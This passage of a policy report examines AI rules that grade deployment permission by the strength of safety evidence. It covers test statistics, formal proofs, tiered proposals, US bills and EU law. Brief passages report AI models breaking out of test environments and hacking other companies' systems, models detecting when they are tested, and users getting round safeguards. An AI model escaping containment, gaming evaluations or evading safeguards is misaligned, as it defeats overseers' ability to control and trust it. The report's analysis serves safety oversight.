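# Regulation that ties permission to deploy AI to the strength of formal assurance

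## What does it mean to tie permission to the strength of evidence?

Most safety regulation requires a company to provide some evidence before it sells a dangerous product. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would also grade that evidence and let a developer do more the stronger it is. A developer with an auditor's report might be allowed to run a small trial, while one who could justify an upper limit on the probability of a stated harm (a quantitative bound) might be allowed to sell the system widely. For the most capable systems, a few proposals call for mathematical proof. Such evidence provides assurance, meaning justified confidence that a safety claim is true.

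Advocates of these rules mostly argue by analogy with other industries. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, argued in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) that makers of cars, medicines and sandwiches must show that their products are safe, and that voluntary promises from AI companies will not hold while each fears losing to a rival. Binding standards would give them a reason to compete on safety. Grading also appeals because it lets a regulator leave a spam filter alone while being strict with a system that could attack a power grid, and it rewards companies that pay for better evidence. The main worry concerns the top grade, where a company needs a proof to get its permit. A proof covers only the rules that were written down, so the company has a reason to write rules that its product can easily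 be proved to follow. The product could then have a valid certificate and still harm the public.

### A shopping agent with a spending cap

In a hypothetical example, a company builds an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in software on its own) to buy household goods. The agent has no bank card. It sends each purchase request to a payment program of perhaps a hundred lines, which holds the card details, tracks the day's spending and refuses any purchase that would take the total past $200.

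The company's engineers first run the agent through 3,000 simulated days, and its daily spending never passes $200. If a hidden fault caused overspending on one day in 1,000, the chance of seeing 3,000 clean days would be about 5% (0.999 to the power of 3,000 is roughly 0.05), so the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than one in 1,000. That holds only if the simulated days are independent and resemble the days customers will actually have. Even then, with 100,000 customers, a rate just under one in 1,000 would mean nearly 100 households overspending every day, and a dishonest seller who learned how to trigger the fault would do so far more often.

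Next the company tries to prove that the payment program stays within the cap. It needs a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Here the specification might be that the program never sends more than $200 in total on any calendar day. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually one that a computer has checked, that a system meets its specification under stated assumptions. In this case, the total starts each day at zero, and the program sends a payment only after checking that the new total would be within the cap. So if the total is within the cap before a request, it is still within the cap afterwards. This holds for every request, in any order.

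This argument doesn't depend on how the agent works. A confused agent, or one a scammer has taken over, still can't make the program send more than $200 in a day. Trying to prove this can also reveal faults that ordinary shopping would not. Suppose the program accepted a request for minus $150, sent no money, and subtracted $150 from its running total. The agent could then spend $350 in a day while the total showed $200. Such a request might never come up in three thousand normal days, but an engineer trying to prove that the total always matches the money sent would get stuck at that step and have to fix the program.

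Proofs about real software are far longer than this one, and a regulator would not want to take the author's word for them. A proof checker is a small program that confirms each step of a formal proof, so the regulator has to trust the checker but not the proof's author. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to memory and hardware), explain in *What the Proofs Assume* that they rely on a proof tool with a deliberately small trusted part, and that a separate checker can recheck its work. They think an error in the proof itself is very unlikely, and they advise readers who want something to worry about to look at the assumptions.

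An assumption is something about the world or the hardware that a proof or test relies on without checking. The cap proof assumes that the clock is right, that the running total survives a power cut, and that the bank charges each payment once. A trial with a real bank might catch a double charge, but the proof cannot, because it assumes that none occurs. The seL4 proofs rest on more assumptions. On one common type of processor, the developers assume that about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code are correct, and the proof does not cover about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The hardware must also work as its model predicts. The proof that secrets do not leak leaves out timing, so an attacker might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

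Residual risk is the harm that can still happen when a system meets its specification. As the seL4 developers say of formal proofs, "They prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Even if every assumption holds, the agent might spend $60 on a space heater that the manufacturer has recalled as a fire hazard, or $180 on concert tickets from a fake website. The proof would still be valid, and the engineers counted days like these as clean because they looked only at the totals. The agent might also find the customer's own card saved in a web browser and pay with that. The specification would still be met, because the payment program would have sent nothing over the cap.

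Testers could narrow this gap more easily than provers could. A person reviewing the purchases can object to the heater even though nobody had thought to forbid it. To prove that the agent buys nothing harmful, someone would first have to define a harmful purchase mathematically, and then describe what purchases do once they arrive. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), a framework for building AI systems with such guarantees, treats that description as a separate component, the world model, which should cover every future effect relevant to the specification. A world model for a spending cap needs little more than arithmetic and a clock, but one for "nothing harmful" would have to include fires, frauds and the people the purchases affect.

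The cap proof is still useful. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes the option of guaranteeing only some modules of a system, which leaves people less to control by hand. The payment program is one such module. Its proof covers one way of losing money, so the engineers can spend their time on the others.

Somebody still has to argue that the whole product is safe enough, usually in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases formally, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an argument, the evidence for it, an objective and a scope. The objective has to be an outcome, such as "the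 system is safe enough", rather than "the design follows the standard" or "we ran the best available tests". The shopping company could include its proof in a safety case, but it would also have to argue that the agent cannot access another card and that somebody will notice bad purchases in time.

In this tradition, the regulator sets a goal and the developer chooses the evidence and defends it, so a law that specifically required a proof would fit poorly. Feakins and colleagues object for roughly that reason to a suggestion that AI safety arguments should become fixed standards. They also think that AI developers build their safety cases too late. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test planes not crashing is only one part of the argument for its safety.

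### Three kinds of rule

The simplest rule sets one standard of evidence for everybody. For example, every shopping agent might need 3,000 clean days, whatever its spending cap. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes something close to this for the company's own part of the industry. It says developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A single standard is easy to understand and hard to argue with, but it is bound to be too high for an agent that can spend $5 a day or too low for one that runs a company's payroll.

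Under another kind of rule, the regulator requires stronger evidence for systems that could do more harm. The $5 agent needs only a few tests, while the payroll agent needs a proof. The Future of Life Institute's tiers, which rise from audits through numerical bounds to formal proof, are an example.

The remaining kind works in reverse, with the evidence a company already has determining the scope it is permitted. The company's 3,000 clean days might be enough for 500 customers with a person approving each purchase, and the proof might let it drop the approvals for small sums. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that its medical pilots leave close supervision "on evidence, not on schedule". One of them lets an AI system from the company Legion Health renew prescriptions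 for drugs such as antidepressants. As the office describes the agreement, a physician reviews each of the first 250 requests before it goes to the pharmacy and must agree with the system more than 98% of the time, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after they go to the pharmacy and must agree more than 99% of the time. From then on, they check a random sample each month.

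Rules like this depend on exactly what the evidence shows. Another Utah company, Doctronic, could originally move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed the agreement to require 250 for each group of medications, presumably because success with one kind of drug is weak evidence of success with another. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had a more basic objection. In April it urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, complaining that nobody had consulted it and warning that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A count of how often doctors agree with individual renewals could easily miss that harm, just as the daily totals missed the recalled heater. The office does limit how many refills a patient can get before seeing a clinician,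 and the board now has a working group that gives feedback on proposals.

Real schemes often mix these kinds. California's rules for self-driving vehicles require a manufacturer to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Each phase requires 50,000 test miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Evidence sets the scope of permission as a manufacturer moves from phase to phase, and hazard sets the evidence required, since heavy vehicles need ten times the miles. The draft text from the state's motor vehicle department (California DMV, 2025) also specified that light vehicles must cover their test miles throughout the conditions in which the manufacturer intends them to drive, so testing only on sunny motorways would not qualify them to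 drive in city fog.

The two graded kinds treat a company with middling evidence very differently. If the hazard determines how much evidence is required, the company gets no permit until it has enough. If the evidence determines the scope of the permit, the company gets a limited one and can collect more evidence while using it. The second arrangement makes sense only where limiting the permit reduces the harm. That is plausible for prescription renewals under a doctor's supervision, but much less so for a system that could help someone build a biological weapon, because giving even one customer access may be too dangerous.

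### What a permit can cover

Regulators can grant permission in finer steps than a yes or no to selling a product, and they can require it before a product exists. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that argues against building AI that could replace people, proposes a legal ceiling on the computation used to train a model. An international agency could raise the ceiling, and so allow larger training runs, if developers reached something like provable safety guarantees.

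The next stage after training is use inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and gives each its own safeguards. A developer's own staff may give a new model real work and real access long before any customer sees it, and a rule that applied only from the point of sale would not cover this internal use.

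Once a system is in public use, a regulator can limit the number of users, the range of tasks or the system's autonomy, meaning how much it does without a person's approval. Utah's prescription pilots limit the tasks (each has a list of roughly 20 to 200 approved drugs) and allow more autonomy in steps. The regulator can also tighten these limits again. If the shopping agent starts buying recalled heaters, the company can bring back human approvals the same afternoon.

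Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is different because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run and alter the model. Nobody can recall the copies. Aguirre wants regulators to assume that users will remove any guardrail they can. For the shopping agent, that would invalidate the proof, or at least make it irrelevant, because a stranger could run the agent without the payment program.

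### Risk tiers and assurance levels

Discussions of these rules often confuse risk tiers with assurance levels. A risk tier groups systems by how much harm they could do, while an assurance level grades how rigorous the evidence behind a claim is. Aguirre describes a guarantee as a probability for some event, together with a reason to believe that number. The assurance level grades the reason, and the risk tier reflects how bad the event could be. A system can be high on either scale and low on the other. The payment program in the example can do little damage, but the evidence for its cap is about as strong as evidence gets.

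*Path to Astra*, from September 2026, gives an example of a risk tier in use. It places OpenAI's model Astra in the company's "Critical" class for cybersecurity, the first model to reach it, because with the right tools and access Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That rating triggers stronger safeguards, but it does not measure how strong the evidence is that those safeguards work.

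The clearest legal definition of an assurance level is in the European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019), which the European Commission has proposed to replace (*The Cybersecurity Act 2*, 2026). An assurance level indicates how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, but "as such does not measure the security" of the product. At the "basic" level, evaluators need only review the technical documents. At "substantial", they look for publicly known weaknesses and test that the security functions work. At "high", they also try to break in, using the methods of skilled attackers. A product with a "basic" certificate may well be more secure than one with a "high" certificate, but evaluators have less reason to be sure that it is secure.

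The Act links the two scales by requiring the assurance level to match the risk of the product's intended use. Many AI proposals make the same link and put both scales in a single row of a table, which probably causes the confusion. In the Future of Life Institute's scheme, "Tier 3" means that a system is dangerous enough that its developer must provide a proof, but the label can sound like a grade the system has earned.

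## Which AI proposals and laws link permission to safety evidence?

The standards that the Future of Life Institute published in February 2025 link permission to safety evidence most tightly. They sort AI systems into tiers by how many of three strengths each system has: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. It is strong in generality if it has a wide scope and can do things it wasn't specifically trained to do. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. The more strengths a system has, the more safety evidence its developer must provide. A system that uses enough computation is placed in the top tier regardless of how many strengths it has.

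| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Qualitative guarantee: national authorities audit the system and try to make it misbehave |
| RT2 | Strong in two | The developer registers with a national authority | Quantitative guarantee: national authorities approve the developer's assessment that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
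| RT3 | Strong in all three | A national authority approves a safety and security plan | Formal guarantee: national authorities certify the developer's proof that the system meets required specifications |
| RT4 | More than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, or more than 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Here a system's hazard tier determines what evidence its developer must produce before deploying it. The developer also needs approval in every country where people can use the system. Developers get no additional permission for exceeding their tier's requirements, so one in RT2 with a formal proof gets the same permission as one with a numerical bound.

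The three strengths measure capability, which is only a rough guide to harm. The institute lists MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play chess, Go and Atari games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. That would put it in RT2, so DeepMind would have to bound the risk of major harm before letting the public play against it. A narrow program that could design dangerous viruses better than any biologist would be in RT1, where an audit is enough.

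OpenAI's Astra can hack without step-by-step guidance, which meets the test for autonomy. It is also a general-purpose model that does expert-level security work. If its expertise extends across a broad range of tasks, as the definition requires, it has all three strengths and belongs in RT3. In February 2025, the institute placed o3, then OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, one tier lower because it lacked autonomy.

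Astra might even belong in RT4. OpenAI does not usually publish how much computation it uses in training, so outsiders can't check directly. But 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would perform 10²⁷ operations in about 116 days, and several companies now have more chips than that. The institute's standards would take Astra off the market until OpenAI proved that it was controllable or, if its training used more than 10²⁷ operations, until governments agreed to lift that limit.

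A proof for RT3 would have to cover cybersecurity, controllability (including never resisting being turned off), a kill switch that nobody can remove, and robustness to malicious use. Each would need a mathematical definition, as the shopping agent's $200 spending cap did, but "malicious use" is much harder to define. The institute hopes AI will help. It expects AI systems to write ordinary code that does what a neural network has learned to do, along with proofs about that code, so that nobody has to deploy the network itself.

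In an earlier version of the table, which the Future of Life Institute drew up in 2023, training with more than 10²⁷ operations required a formal proof certified by an international agency. The 2025 version prohibits that much computation, so a company can no longer get a permit for such a model by proving the required properties. The institute also moved certification to national authorities and dropped "alignment with human values" from the list of things to prove. Dropping it makes the proof slightly more feasible, since nobody has a mathematical definition of human values.

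The 2023 table was stricter in its lower tiers, where developers who needed a numerical bound also needed approval of their safety plan before training. Now they only have to register. The table was also more sensible there, because the tiers followed Anthropic's classification of systems by the harm they could do, so a program that only played chess needed no evidence.

### A limit that proof could raise

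The figures in RT4 match the legal ceiling on computation that Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, proposes in *Keep the Future Human*. The essay's *Appendixes* describe a possible route to it. The US government would first ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10²⁷ operations. Within about a year it would require them to register runs above 10²⁵, and large clusters of chips would need regular permission from a remote regulator to keep computing. Other countries would then join an agreement under an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The hardware controls would start at clusters capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second, and a cluster running at that speed would take more than 30 years to reach the 10²⁷ ceiling.

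The agency could lower the ceiling if better algorithms let developers do more with less computation. If it raised the ceiling in return for provable safety, it would reverse the logic of the tiers, because the evidence would determine how much computation developers may use.

The incentive to produce a proof is weakened because the agency would raise the limit for every company, so one that worked for years on a proof would share the reward with rivals that had done none of the work. The proof would also have to be about a design, or about smaller systems that might behave differently, because nobody may train the larger system until the limit rises.

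Aguirre proposes making developers of highly capable, general and autonomous AI strictly liable, meaning that they would pay for any harm it caused even if they had been careful. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system was provably safe, or by using a risk analysis to show that the expected harm was negligible. It would make that argument in a safety case, which a government agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve.

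His own version of the tier table doesn't require formal verification even for RT3, the top tier. The developer must instead present a safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level and that the system meets a list of specifications. These include alignment with human values, which the institute had dropped. A safety case could contain a formal proof, but it could also rest on tests and argument, and people can at least argue about human values without first expressing them in mathematics. So the advocates of these tiers don't all agree that the top one should require a proof.

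### Bills before Congress

Some of these proposals would have sounded fairly normal in Washington in 2023, when OpenAI was calling for governments to license powerful models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government then began to worry about overregulation and oppose the states' attempts to regulate. The mood changed again in the summer of 2026, after AI models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems.

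The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill before Congress, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Nextgov, in *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), reports that developers could not sell an advanced system until it met the bill's safety criteria. The evidence would come from outside evaluators and from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. One of the bill's stated purposes is to base regulatory decisions on "empirical testing". The bill would apply a single standard to all advanced systems and place the burden of meeting it on the developer.

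*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, by December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft. The proposals differ mainly in who judges the evidence and who has to act when it is poor.

| Proposal | Who judges the evidence | Who has to make the case |
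|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers that the government licenses | The government, to stop a model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The company, to meet government standards; the government, to block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The company, to get approval |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators that certify themselves | The government, in court, to stop a model |

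Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with sponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its duties grow with the size of the company, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks by the time it deploys the model. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that it does. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, the company must retain a government-licensed independent verifier to assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

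The bill requires more evidence for greater hazards, but it uses money to measure hazard. A company that had spent $9 billion on AI would not need a verifier, however dangerous its model was. The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which could be a problem if dangerous models get cheaper to build.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also defines "adequate" in an unusual way for a safety rule. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a model had expected benefits of $100 billion and a one-in-20 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $50 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. A nuclear regulator would be unlikely to accept odds like that for a power station, even if it produced very cheap electricity.

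The FRONTIER Act would let developers release models without permission. A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack the model carries out on its own, would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and either could be renewed only on a fresh finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. Ignoring an order could cost the developer up to $10 million a day for each violation.

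Missing evidence has milder consequences. A developer that broke the verification rules would face fines of up to $1 million a day per violation, but its model could stay in use unless the government could show an imminent catastrophe. That would be hard to show for a model that nobody had examined properly.

The bill addresses the quality of evidence through its rules for verifiers. To get a licence, a verifier would have to submit its proposed benchmarks and methods, and the regulator would have to find every part of the plan adequate. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the fault and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. A verifier could presumably accept a formal proof as part of its assessment, but a company with a proof would gain no wider permission than one with ordinary tests, and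 the bill has no scale for comparing proofs with tests.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-led the July bill, has since revised it without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The July version would have overridden state laws on frontier safety. The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place but, as Hashim and colleagues note, still contains no binding federal safety standards.

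The SAFE AI Act would link permission to release AI models to evidence of their safety. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, 2026) listed civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. A discussion draft followed on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

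Hashim and colleagues consider this draft the strongest of the three bills. Government evaluators would test models before release and before a company's own staff used them. The models would have to meet government standards, which could in principle require anything from test results to proofs. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified amount of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would not apply for 18 months.

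The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, comes closest to a conventional licence. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and could not release one without safety evidence. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the bill sets a single approval requirement for advanced models and does not grant broader permission to developers with unusually strong evidence.

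A separate set of Senate talks has been moving more slowly. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill within a week. A few days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that no text had been published. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care, which would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the proposal, the government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

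During those talks, the Future of Life Institute joined Americans for Responsible Innovation and many others in signing a letter to the Senate (ARI, 2026). The signatories asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, which they called the minimum they would expect, but not for numerical bounds or proofs. Although a joint letter is always a compromise, this one gives some idea of how far the institute's own tiers go beyond what a broad coalition will currently endorse.

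Anthropic's draft is the weakest of the proposals. Politico obtained it in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. As in the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

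Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that Anthropic's draft bill has no standards or licences for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complained that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

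Hashim also found some good in the draft, including rules on company security and on models that escape containment. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals sensible policies that Congress should act on. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise the draft after the criticism.

Some lawmakers want the power to stop an AI system once it looks dangerous, instead of assessing evidence in advance. A July bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Such an emergency power can be combined with a permit requirement, but by itself it doesn't make companies produce evidence.

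### Approval without a licensing law

The US government already has more influence over AI releases than its laws give it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review (Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The review is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before release (Mills, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, 2026). Yet Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, would in effect formalise what the administration is doing now. The White House has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

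Officials can use export law to put pressure on AI developers. Mills reports that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers had found ways around their safety guardrails. In a sense the department was responding to evidence, since it narrowed Anthropic's permission because a safeguard had failed. But Anthropic could not have looked up beforehand how strong its guardrails had to be.

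An informal system can move faster than Congress, and it may well have kept some dangerous models off the market. But a company cannot plan its safety work around an unwritten standard. Good relations with officials might count for more than good evidence, and rivals and the public would struggle to tell which had decided the outcome. Of the three kinds of rule, this is closest to a single standard for everybody, except that officials can change it from one model to the next.

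### What companies require of themselves

Evidence can already widen what a company's developers may do with a model. Under the policy OpenAI set out in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The company's own reviewers assess the evidence, and a model that fails stays at its current stage. Utah's prescription pilots similarly lighten supervision after a good record, but the state wrote those conditions and can enforce them, whereas OpenAI can rewrite its own conditions.

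Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer could be fined for breaking the rules in its own published framework. The framework would have to cover how the company decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. The company would still choose its own risk thresholds, within minimum requirements that the regulator set. Unless those requirements were demanding, a cautious company that published strict thresholds would be easier to punish than a careless one that published loose ones.

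### The laws already in force

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They do not need the state's approval to release a model, and they can release one with weak safety evidence as long as they have made the required disclosures. Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad.

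Another California bill, SB 813, introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, proposed voluntary certification of AI developers by state-approved private bodies. A certified developer would have a defence if sued over an injury or property damage. As with Aguirre's liability rules, the reward for evidence was legal protection, and a company could sell its product without certification. The certifier's standards would matter a great deal, because an injured customer could lose a case because the developer had met them.

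The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a permit, at least for some systems. Its requirements are stricter for more hazardous uses. Before putting a system on the market for a high-risk use such as hiring or credit scoring, the provider must show through an assessment that it meets the Act's requirements on matters like accuracy, human oversight and risk management. For most of these uses, however, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

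General-purpose models fall under different rules, which EU lawmakers added after ChatGPT appeared. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its provider must test it, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The provider doesn't need approval before release, but the European Commission can later fine the provider and restrict or withdraw the model. In this respect, the EU is stricter with hiring tools than with frontier models, because a hiring tool must pass an assessment before anyone can sell it.

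None of these laws requires a formal proof, and neither would the FRONTIER Act. The accounts of the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts describe tests and outside assessments. The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closest to a quantitative guarantee, since they require providers to test against "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. A provider might decide, for example, that a hiring tool may wrongly reject no more than a certain share of qualified applicants. The rules require thresholds that suit the system's purpose but do not set the numbers, and passing a test gives weaker assurance than a justified limit on how often the system will fail in use.

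## How can safety evidence be ranked, from tests to proofs?

The shopping company's engineers inferred a limit of one failure in 1,000 days from 3,000 days without a failure, and the same reasoning works for any number of trials. If a system fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the failure rate that would produce such a run only 5% of the time, so they solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

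The company would need 3 million days without a failure to support a failure rate of one in a million per day. A single failure in n days would raise the upper limit on that rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The 95% confidence level is a choice. From the original 3,000 days, the company can also be 63% confident that the rate is below one in 3,000, or 26% confident that it is below one in 10,000. A rule that specified a failure rate without a confidence level would let the company pick whichever statement sounded best. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely, and concludes that its failure rate is "probably" less than one in a million miles. That conclusion holds with 63% confidence, but at 95% confidence the limit rises to three in a million miles.

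### The billion-hour problem

Aircraft designers often work to a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) explains how this limit follows from the total hours a fleet flies. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, fly about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten subsystems that can each cause a catastrophe in ten ways, there are a hundred possible catastrophic failures. To expect none of them in the fleet's lifetime, designers must keep each one to no more than about once in a billion hours.

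Showing by testing, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once per billion hours would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would take more than three centuries. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would take 114 years.

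Engineers have tried several ways around this. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

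In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that testing and repair improve software more and more slowly because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is another long run without failures. A developer that retrains an AI model after each failure has the same problem, probably in a worse form, because retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the failure.

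Watching a program run without failing gives only limited evidence of how long it will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for t hours without failing, should give even odds that it will last another t hours. To justify even odds of a million more hours after a test of only 1,000, they must have more or less believed before the test that the program would last that long.

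Faster testing can work for systems that make few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input an hour, each testable in a tenth of a second, would need about 32 years of testing to meet the aircraft target. With one input a day, it would need 16 months. A shopping agent might well fall in this range. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that fast simulation had mostly shifted the doubt to whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the results can recognise a failure.

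Another approach is to combine safeguards. If two monitors each miss one attack in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in a million. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests such calculations for AI, for example for several models that each check for malicious inputs. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can test whether failures are independent. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers would overestimate the system's reliability a thousandfold.

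An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, also provides direct evidence against independence. Programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard for everybody. AI monitors that learned from similar data would presumably miss the same problems even more often.

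Testing is still useful to a regulator. Rushby thinks random testing can feasibly measure failure rates down to about one in 10,000, which is good enough for many products. But it cannot show that a catastrophe is as unlikely as people would want.

### Tests that resemble use

The rule of three applies only if each kind of input appears as often in the trials as it will in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a product's reliability is specific to a particular environment, and that engineers had no method for converting a result from one environment to another.

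Deployment can also change the environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would make miles driven before then a poor guide to later safety. Attackers make the problem worse because they choose the inputs. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and running more tests of the same kind would not correct for that.

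### Three ladders for guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that, for dangerous systems, developers should reason from an explicit model of the world instead of relying on tests. It ranks methods of checking a system, which it calls verifiers, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
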